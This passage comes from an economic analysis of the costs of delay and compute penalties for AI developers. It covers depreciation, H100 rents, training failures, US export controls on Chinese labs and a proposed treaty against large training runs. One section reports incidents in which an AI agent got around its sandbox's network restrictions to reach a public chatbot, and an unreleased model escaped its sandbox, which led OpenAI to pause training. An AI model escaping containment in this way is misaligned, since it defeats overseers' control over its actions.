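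The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

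If δ rises in proportion to the pace of progress, a laboratory that used to lose 8% a month now loses about 11% at METR's lower figure and 15% at its main one. A three-month delay then costs it $571 million or $732 million, up from $427 million. A developer that used to lose 1% a month would lose $111 million in three months at the main figure, still less than the cost of doubling its compute (our calculations). Faster progress widens the gap between the two kinds of developer in losses from delay, but it doesn't change which penalty either prefers.

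Whether a laboratory's loss depends on its rivals' progress or its own depends on what the rule delays. If the rule delays one finished model, the model's quality stays fixed while rivals improve, so its value falls. METR's finding therefore implies a larger loss mainly for Anthropic's competitors. If the rule delays a laboratory's whole research programme, the laboratory loses the progress it would have made, so a fast laboratory loses more per month than a slow one. Anthropic would then lose more too.

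Research programmes now depend on new models, so the two kinds of delay can merge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive to double overall progress, because researchers are only one input and their ideas also need computing time for experiments. Staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. A laboratory that finishes a model late also starts using it late to develop the next one. It loses only the new model's advantage over the old one, but the formula omits this loss unless V includes the model's use inside the company.

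Cotra also reasons that algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, since compute has not sped up. Applying that speedup to the threefold yearly gain would shorten the longest run worth doing from eight months to between three and four (our calculation).

METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The company accepted public criticism for not being more open in order to protect that information, which suggests that it values its lead highly.

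Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, finds no comparable change in the company's own work. Some components of its AI research are becoming automated, but humans remain involved, and the report concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. In an interview in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

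These statements need not conflict. AI can speed up debugging and the preparation of new versions while overall research advances at its old pace, and the interview took place weeks after the report. Faster launches matter to a rival's customers even if each brings a smaller improvement, because they can switch to a newer model sooner. If the October finding still holds, a laboratory competing mainly with Google loses about as much per month of delay as it did a year ago, while one competing mainly with Anthropic loses more.

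### A laboratory that accepted a delay

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. An AI agent in a training sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*Beijing Business Today*), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. It also reports that the company later said it would not restart the affected run but would begin a new one with stronger measures against such behaviour.

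北京商报 notes that this was the company's second pause within three months. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had stopped frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company also delayed a model close to release. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar."

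The pause shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes accept an avoidable delay, but it is poor evidence that delay costs little. With the invented figures, eleven days of delay cost about $57 million at δ = 8% and $7 million at δ = 1%. Leaving the chips for a three-month, $200 million run idle for that long would cost about $24 million (our calculations). None of these sums is large beside a model worth $2 billion, so a laboratory with a high δ could easily have made the same choice. The affected model lost more than eleven days, because OpenAI also threw away the training already done.

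北京商报 reports that OpenAI's pause applied only to internal development, so the company kept selling ChatGPT and access to its API. If OpenAI was short of capacity, it might also have used some of the idle chips to serve paying customers, although it has not said that it did.

Its rivals were slowing down too, so the pause put it at less of a disadvantage. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen some of its training environments and stopped non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Earlier in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with other laboratories. Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic had said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. These statements suggest that the laboratories think a month's delay hurts them much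 less when their rivals are delayed too, which is why games of mutual restraint depend heavily on whether each side can see what the others are doing.

A developer that evades the limits can't expect that relief. It loses months while others carry on, and it gets no credit with governments or customers for being careful. OpenAI acted under political pressure, days before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and restarting at once might have hurt it more than waiting.

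### Developers who can afford to be late

Many developers are not in this position. For example, a company that trains a model to run its own factories needs one that can do the job, not the best in the world. If the model will be equally useful for about eight years, each month of delay removes roughly 1% of the benefit. By the formula, such a developer would rather be ten months late than double its compute.

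Waiting can even save a developer money. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls by about 12% a month. A developer that starts the $200 million run three months later saves about $62 million, slightly more than the $59 million it loses at δ = 1% (our calculations). It saves nothing if the rule instead lengthens a run already under way.

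Commercial followers lack this protection, although they too arrive after the leaders. A follower sells a capability that other companies already offer, and its customers compare prices. Todd notes that competition from open-source models pushes prices below the value customers get. If the price of a given capability falls as fast as the cost of training it, a follower's revenue falls by 12% for every month it is late, compared with 8% in the leading laboratory's example. A three-month delay would then cost it 31% of the model's value.

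The argument that latecomers lose little therefore holds for developers that want a model for their own use, but much less for those that sell one. A developer that wants a model for its own use has less reason to break a limit on training, since it can usually buy the capability from someone else. It has a motive to evade mainly when nobody will sell to it or when it doesn't trust the seller.

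## What it costs to keep ageing chips on one run

An extra month of training costs a developer money even if it owns its chips and pays no rent. The developer records depreciation on the chips, their resale value falls, some break, and none can do other work in the meantime. These costs overlap, so adding all four would count part of the loss twice.

The accounting charge spreads out a payment the developer has already made, which slowing the run doesn't change. The real cost of another month depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the chips. If it would sell them, the cost is the fall in their resale price. If it would rent them out or train another model, the cost is the lost rent or the value of that model. In a competitive market, the rent roughly covers the fall in value plus interest, power and upkeep. Power and upkeep are separate costs only if the chips would otherwise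 be sold or stand idle.

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes between what a chip cost, what it earns inside the company, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing capability would cost today. People who argue about ageing chips often use one of these values as evidence about another.

### What the accounts record

Companies usually write off servers in equal yearly amounts over a "useful life", the period they expect to use them. The length of that period greatly affects reported profit. In *GPU Depreciation Explained*, Sean (2026) calculates that $1 billion of servers costs $333 million a year if written off over three years, $200 million over five and $167 million over six. Sean also lists the useful lives that the largest buyers use, but these are for servers in general because the buyers' filings don't list AI chips separately.

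| Company | Useful life of servers in the latest annual report | Last reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the 2025 report |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 years in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 years in fiscal 2023 |

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions on the same day. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute its cut to faster technical development, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, mostly in the cloud business. According to Deep Quarry, Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in late 2024, and forecast another $0.6 billion for 2025.

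Meta (2025) expected that assuming a longer useful life for its equipment would reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs found in the company's filings that the reported reduction was $2.92 billion, which raised net income by $2.59 billion. The change did not affect the work Meta's chips did or the cash it had paid for them.

Microsoft kept the same range of useful lives for its servers in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. It then extended the useful life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. That lowers the yearly depreciation on the buildings. Alphabet's total depreciation has kept climbing because it is buying so much equipment. It reached $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $9.5 billion a year earlier, according to Alphabet's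 *Form 10-Q* (2026).

### Whether the lives are too long

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation, by his estimate by about $176 billion for 2026 to 2028. The history gives him some support. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) recounts that companies once commonly assumed server lives of three or four years. Until recently, almost every change to the assumed life raised reported profit. Amazon has also cut its estimate and retired some equipment early, which shows that six years can be too long for some equipment.

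Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Cooper also rejects the accusation, for different reasons. Accounting rules base the estimate on how long a particular company plans to use its equipment, so two companies can give different answers for the same chip. A company that sells its servers after three years should write off only the part of the price it won't recover from the buyer. A company whose estimate is too long also faces higher charges later, or a loss when it scraps the equipment.

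Cooper shows that the estimates can be honest, but not that they are right. The oldest H100s are about four years old, so nobody has seen how much useful work they do in their sixth year. Cooper concedes that depreciation charges in the early years may be too low, because US rules don't require companies to depreciate each part of a data centre over its own lifespan. Rajgopal adds that a chip that still runs can be economically obsolete if a rival can buy the same capability for much less.

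If Burry is right, a slowed run costs more than the accounts show. A $1 billion cluster loses $16.7 million in value a month if it is written off over five years, but $27.8 million a month over three (our calculation). Rental prices provide a check on both figures that doesn't rely on a company's own estimate.

### What an H100 rents for

When Amazon began renting out H100s in July 2023, it listed a server with eight of them at about $98 an hour, or $12.29 per chip. Smaller providers charged less, but chips were so scarce that customers still paid around $8 an hour for each one. By October 2024, when the developer Eugene Cheah wrote the essay *$2 H100s*, the price had fallen to about $2 on several resale markets. Supply had caught up, and companies that had reserved more chips than they needed were renting out the surplus. Amazon cut its list price by 44% in June 2025.

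The price has since recovered. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 rents rose again in the last full week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The most likely cause is demand for running models, which has also strained OpenAI's capacity. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour that week and has a little over twice the H100's peak speed, so the H100 may even cost less per operation, although the two prices come from different measures.

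The hourly rent fell from $8 in 2023 to $2.74 in 2026, or about 30% a year on average (our calculation). That is close to the 33% a year expected if new chips do 1.49 times as much work per dollar each year. But nearly all of the fall came early, and the rent for an H100 rose between late 2024 and late 2026. This recovery is the best evidence for Nadella's side. At $2.74 an hour, a chip that is never idle brings in about $24,000 a year (our calculation), far more than any plausible depreciation charge on it. However, the recovery happened during a shortage, and Rajgopal warns that prices in the thin market for used chips can be misleadingly high or low.

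### What breaks during a longer run

In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training the largest model (405 billion parameters) on 16,384 H100s. That is one every three hours, or about 14 for every thousand chip-months (our calculations). Faulty chips caused 148, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. The rest came from software bugs, network cables, other hardware and maintenance.

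One broken chip can stop the whole cluster, because every chip has to contribute to each step. If a failure meant starting again, a run of this size would have about one chance in 2,400 of getting through a single day (our calculation). Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model and everything else needed to resume training. A failure then costs only the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart:

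share of time lost = saving time ÷ interval + (interval ÷ 2 + restart time) ÷ time between failures

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each failure. The total time lost is smallest when the interval between checkpoints is the square root of twice the product of the saving time and the time between failures. If saving stops the chips for half a minute and a restart takes five minutes (both figures are invented), we calculate that Meta's cluster should have saved every 14 minutes and would have lost about 10% of its time. Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went into effective training.

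The formula doesn't include the length of the run. A run that takes twice as long on the same chips has twice as many failures but loses the same share of its time. That share grows with the number of chips. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 25,000 chips would lose about 13% of its time, and one of 12,500 would lose about 8% (our calculations). The example assumes quick restarts, and runs with slow warm-ups, such as Beam's, lose more.

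Broken parts also cost money. The 220 faults in chips and their memory correspond to about 9% of the chips per year. If each fault required a new chip at $40,000, a 25,000-chip cluster would need $7.6 million of replacements a month (our calculations). The actual cost is probably lower, because technicians can clear some faults by resetting or repairing the chip, and the manufacturer may pay for others. However, Meta's chips were new, so its figures don't show how often chips fail in their fourth or fifth year.

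### Six more months on a $1 billion cluster

Suppose a developer pays $1 billion for a cluster of 25,000 chips, or $40,000 per chip including its share of the servers and network. The run is planned to take six months, but evasion halves the useful work each chip does per day, so it takes twelve.

Written off evenly over five years, the cluster costs $16.7 million a month, and the six extra months cost $100 million. Electricity adds about $12 million if each chip, with its cooling and its share of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. (All figures in this example are our calculations.)

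The developer could instead buy a second cluster of the same size on the first day and finish on time. If it has other work for the second cluster after six months, or can sell it at book value, the second cluster also costs the run $100 million. The developer then gets the model six months sooner for the same money.

The comparison changes if the chips lose value faster at first. The next table shows how much value a $1 billion cluster loses in each half of its first year. The developer loses the first-half amount by buying a second cluster and selling it after six months, and the second-half amount by keeping the original cluster on the run.

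| How the value falls | Second cluster, months 1–6 | Original cluster, months 7–12 | Extra cost of keeping the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over five years | $100m | $100m | $0m |
| Evenly over three years | $167m | $167m | $0m |
| By a third each year | $184m | $150m | $34m |
| By half each year | $293m | $207m | $86m |

Fast ageing makes every extra month more expensive, but it also makes new chips a worse purchase than chips that have already lost part of their value. Even in the last row, finishing on time costs only $86 million more than finishing six months late, which a leading laboratory would readily pay.

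Rental prices suggest that all the amounts in the first row are too low for late 2026. At $2.74 an hour, a chip costs about $2,000 a month to rent, so six months on a 25,000-chip cluster is worth $300 million. Rental prices are higher partly because they also cover power, buildings, staff and idle time between customers, and partly because of the chip shortage. A developer that could have rented out the cluster for those six months gives up roughly three times the cost in its accounts.

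If the developer can't use or sell the second cluster afterwards, the cluster costs the full $1 billion. In the earlier example of a $2 billion model that loses 8% of its value a month, a six-month delay cost $762 million. Adding the $100 million for the original chips brings the cost of finishing late to $862 million, so even this impatient developer would accept the delay. It would buy the second cluster only if it expected to recover at least 14% of the price.

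### Fewer chips or slower chips

A developer can also finish six months late because it uses half as many chips. The delay is the same as when every chip runs at half speed, but the cost is very different.

| Run | Chips | Months | Chip-months | Charge over five years' life | At October 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 25,000 | 6 | 150,000 | $100m | $300m |
| Half the chips | 12,500 | 12 | 150,000 | $100m | $300m |
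| All chips at half speed | 25,000 | 12 | 300,000 | $200m | $600m |

(Our calculations.)

The run on half the chips may even need slightly fewer chip-months than planned, because a smaller cluster loses less time to failures. If something slows each chip instead, the developer faces the delay and also pays for the whole cluster for every added month. At a tenth of the normal speed, the six-month run would occupy the cluster for five years and use up the entire $1 billion.

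This difference exists only if the chips left out of the smaller run can be used for other work. A developer that owns 25,000 chips and leaves half of them switched off for a year saves little beyond electricity and repairs. A developer can also recover part of the cost of a slowed run if its chips wait for hours at a time and can be used to serve customers during the gaps. Short waits between steps don't allow this, because the chips must be ready to resume.

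### Chips with no better use

In late 2026, most owners of H100s had a better use for them than keeping them on one run. On the assumptions above, electricity for one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, about 4% of the rent, so rents would have to fall very far before it made sense to switch the chip off. Even a developer with no more training to do could rent its chips to someone else.

Some owners can't sell or rent out their chips, because the law forbids a sale, nobody else can use their specialised equipment, or offering the chips for rent would reveal that they exist. For them, an extra month costs only electricity and repairs, since the purchase price is already spent. On the $1 billion cluster, extending the run from six months to twelve would cost between $12 million and $57 million, depending on how many faulty chips need replacing, compared with $300 million at market rents (our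 calculation).

Such an owner can still lose out by keeping old chips if they use electricity that newer ones could use. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt and an H100 about 0.7, so the B200 does roughly 60% more operations with the same power (our calculation). A developer that can buy B200s but has no spare power gives up useful work by keeping H100s on a slow run. Replacing them also takes time, since new chips may need different cooling or even a new building, as Rajgopal notes. A developer that can't obtain newer chips loses nothing by leaving the old ones in place, and doubling the compute it needs hardly deters it unless the extra months do.

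## Developers short of chips: when missing compute becomes delay

Chinese AI companies are the best-observed developers who can't simply buy more chips. US export controls limit which chips they can import and, since November 2026, how much computing power they can rent abroad. Like an evader with a fixed number of chips, these companies need twice as many months for a run that takes twice the chip-months, though they aren't evading a limit on training.

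### What the controls restrict

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It calculated as fast as an H100 for AI training, so any penalty came from chips waiting for each other's data. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on links and judged chips by their computing performance instead, which ended legal sales of the H800.

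The Commerce Department has since both loosened and tightened its export rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H800, case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. In November it closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access,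 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s (our calculation).

### DeepSeek's V3 and the wait for V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips and released it in December 2024, more than a year after legal sales of the H800 had ended. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 chips and that training took 2.788 million chip-hours in all. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This sum covers only chip time for the final training, not earlier experiments or salaries.

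The company's figures are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that is about a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is within the normal range for large runs (our calculations). The slow links therefore did not delay the run severely. They may still have lengthened it, because DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed on this chip. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), credits the result to designing the model and software around the hardware. It also notes that larger rivals had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

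A cluster of 2,048 chips severely limits the size of a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. At the speed of the V3 run, DeepSeek's cluster would need about 11 months to train GPT-4 and three years to train GPT-5. The 760 H100s that the 2026 rule allows would need nearly five months to train another V3 and about two and a half years to train GPT-4 (our calculations).

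The delay to DeepSeek's next model is known mainly from press reports. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The attempts ran into persistent technical problems, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and missed a launch planned for May. One source also blamed slow data labelling. On this account, DeepSeek lost months because the chips it could get were hard to use, though it may have had enough of them.

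DeepSeek spent the rest of 2025 releasing improved versions of V3. Epoch AI's figures for training compute barely change between V3 and the V3.1 of August 2025, which suggests that the company was adding later stages of training to the same base. V4 came in April 2026, 16 months after V3. A shortage of usable chips could explain the long interval, but DeepSeek may instead have found ways to improve the old base with little compute and seen no need to hurry.

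### From missing chips to months behind

A developer with a fixed cluster can absorb a modest penalty by training for longer. Doubling the chip-months would have stretched V3's pre-training from 54 days to 108. A tenfold penalty would have stretched it to almost 18 months, about twice the longest run worth doing. A developer that far short of chips will train a smaller model and reach the larger one's quality later, when its chips and methods have improved. The wait is

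delay = ln(shortfall) ÷ growth rate of the developer's effective compute

where the shortfall is the factor by which its compute falls short, through a penalty or a lack of chips. The table applies the formula, with algorithms improving threefold a year (our calculations).

| Growth of the developer's own compute | Delay from a twofold shortfall | Delay from a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8-fold a year, the past pace of the largest runs | 3 months | 10 months |
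| Twofold a year | 5 months | 15 months |
| None | 8 months | 25 months |

The same compute penalty therefore delays a developer more than twice as long when its stock of chips is fixed as when it grows at the pace of the frontier. Rules that stop an evader from acquiring chips lengthen the delay from every compute penalty, even if the evader keeps all the chips it already has.

The formula also assumes that a developer with few chips has methods as good as everyone else's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that laboratories also need chips for experiments, such as testing whether a method still works at a larger scale. A chip shortage can then slow a developer's research as well as its final run, unless the developer can copy others' results.

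### How many months behind

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measures the gap by treating models as students sitting an exam. It gives each model one capability score and each task one difficulty score, chosen to fit the results as well as possible under the formula

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

The lag is the time since the best US models had the same capability score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and found that the model scored about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had roughly 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task (our calculation from the scores).

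DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference from CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on science questions and school mathematics competitions, where both models score close to the maximum. On CAISI's own private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, although the estimate averages very different skills.

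CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared both Chinese models with US ones on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks.

| Model and release date | Tests | Months behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's selection | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | British government, narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
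| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US government, five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | British government, narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government, cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government, all fields | 6 |

Earlier gaps were mostly longer. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. AISI's tests in 2025 put open-weight models, which anyone can download, 6 to 10 months behind. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages shrink automatically as leading models approach the maximum score, so they are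 weaker evidence than the lags in months.

Then in July Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a ranking of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was far behind US frontier models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI based its cyber score for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

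By contrast, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. On balance, the gap between Chinese and US models probably narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026, to between four and eight months. The government tests took place before OpenAI and Google released their strongest models of the autumn. All the estimates compare public releases, so they miss any lead US laboratories have in unreleased models.

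The gap hasn't followed the controls closely. It persisted but did not grow steadily after the government tightened the rules in 2023, and it was narrowing before the November 2026 rule. This is partly because controls take time to have an effect. A company can train for years on chips it bought before a ban, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, and new chips take time to install and use. The November rule is too recent to have changed any of these measurements.

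### Whether the controls caused the gap

Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first export controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison, but it does include companies outside China. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US, so European developers have lagged too, although they could buy Nvidia's best chips. Mistral Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1 from January. The comparison is rough because Medium 3 was a mid-sized model, but it shows that a company can fall behind without export controls.

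A developer may be short of chips because it lacks money. According to CAISI, Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about half the cost of the hypothetical $200 million run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as Z.AI and the Shanghai company MiniMax combined. Chinese start-ups could hardly have matched that spending even in a free market. Lack of money explains less of the shortage in 2026. Z.AI's market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in July. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). By our calculation, $150 million would rent about 1,800 B200s for a year at the late-November price, enough for roughly a dozen V3 runs.

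US laboratories may also have stronger staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who join US institutions stay there. Data could also matter, since slow labelling may have caused part of DeepSeek's 2025 delay. But nobody has measured how many months of delay either factor causes.

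Copying a rival's new method also takes time. Even a company that understood the method on the day of release would need about three months to train a model with it, so chip controls would have to add only about a month to produce a four-month gap.

Other factors narrow the gap and can hide the effect of the controls. The most important is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. In an essay, Epoch AI guesses with low confidence that distillation cuts a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. In one test of the idea, the open model Olmo 3 beat its best open rivals of similar size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba,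 Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International.

Smuggled and rented chips have helped too. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is about a million chips (our calculation) at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed for the $1 billion cluster. DeepSeek used about one five-hundredth of that number for V3. The chips are spread over many owners, who also need chips to serve customers.

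The delay formula gives a rough check on how these factors combine. If Chinese companies have a tenth of the compute and equally good methods, and everyone's compute grows at the past pace of the largest runs, the formula implies a lag of ten months. The average lag of seven months corresponds to a shortfall of less than fivefold (our calculation). Distillation, copying and uncounted chips could plausibly explain the difference. But a smaller true shortage with no distillation would produce the same lag, and the formula doesn't show why the companies have so few chips.

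Events in late 2026 make the causes of delay a little easier to separate. US laboratories had become better at blocking distillation before the rule on rented chips took effect. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who attributes the delay partly to the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule came too late in the month to have caused much of the delay, but the source expects that it could push the release into 2027.

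Two internal estimates give the effects in months. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. By the formula, distillation reduces the compute they need by a factor of two to four (our calculation), close to Epoch AI's guess. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If the time between releases depends only on compute, half of Moonshot's useful capacity must be abroad (our calculation). Both estimates come from unnamed people, and companies that want a rule relaxed have a reason to stress how much it slows them.

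The controls therefore probably account for some of the gap, and for more of it in 2026, when the leading Chinese companies could afford chips they weren't allowed to use. The evidence isn't enough to tell how many months the controls add, but it supports the narrower point that a shortage delays developers who can't buy chips, since both companies describe their loss as later releases.

### Where an evading developer differs

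A developer evading a limit on training would lack much of the help that has kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. DeepSeek could publish its methods, recruit openly and run its chips in one cluster at normal efficiency. An evader has to hide its training as well as cope with any shortage of chips, so it would get less computing done with the same number of chips.

An evader might also have fewer rivals to learn from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and returning researchers. They ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. A country that advances mainly on its own would continue at nearly the same pace, while one that depends on copying would slow down with the leaders. An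 evader that relied on distillation would also slow down under a worldwide limit, because nobody would be releasing stronger models for it to copy.

In other ways, a secret project could do better than the Chinese companies have. Moonshot has to divide its chips between research and customers, and Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that it stopped taking new subscriptions in July because demand for K3 exceeded its computing capacity. A secret project would have no subscribers to serve, and a state could pool chips that now belong to competing companies, which would reduce or remove the shortage for a single run. The months that DeepSeek or Moonshot lose are therefore a poor guide to the delay facing a government willing to give one project most of the country's chips.

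## A hidden project under a treaty that slows progress

A government would have reason to hide such a project if it had signed a treaty against large training runs. No such treaty exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can visit. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, could cap their production, and would ban research into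 more efficient training methods and better AI chips. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

If the treaty worked, chips and training methods would improve more slowly, and budgets would grow more slowly. The longest training run worth doing lasts 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of all three, so it would get longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates this limit for a developer who breaks the treaty.

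### From 4.5 months to two years

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, compares today's growth rates with assumed rates under the treaty. The growth rates in the table are Rahman's, and we calculated the contributions to g.

| What improves | Growth per year today | Contribution to g | Growth per year under the treaty | Contribution to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.37× | 0.315 | 1.06× | 0.058 |
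| Algorithms | 3× | 1.099 | 1.5× | 0.405 |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1.253 | 1.03× | 0.030 |
| Total (g) | | 2.67 | | 0.493 |
| Longest run worth doing (1/g) | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

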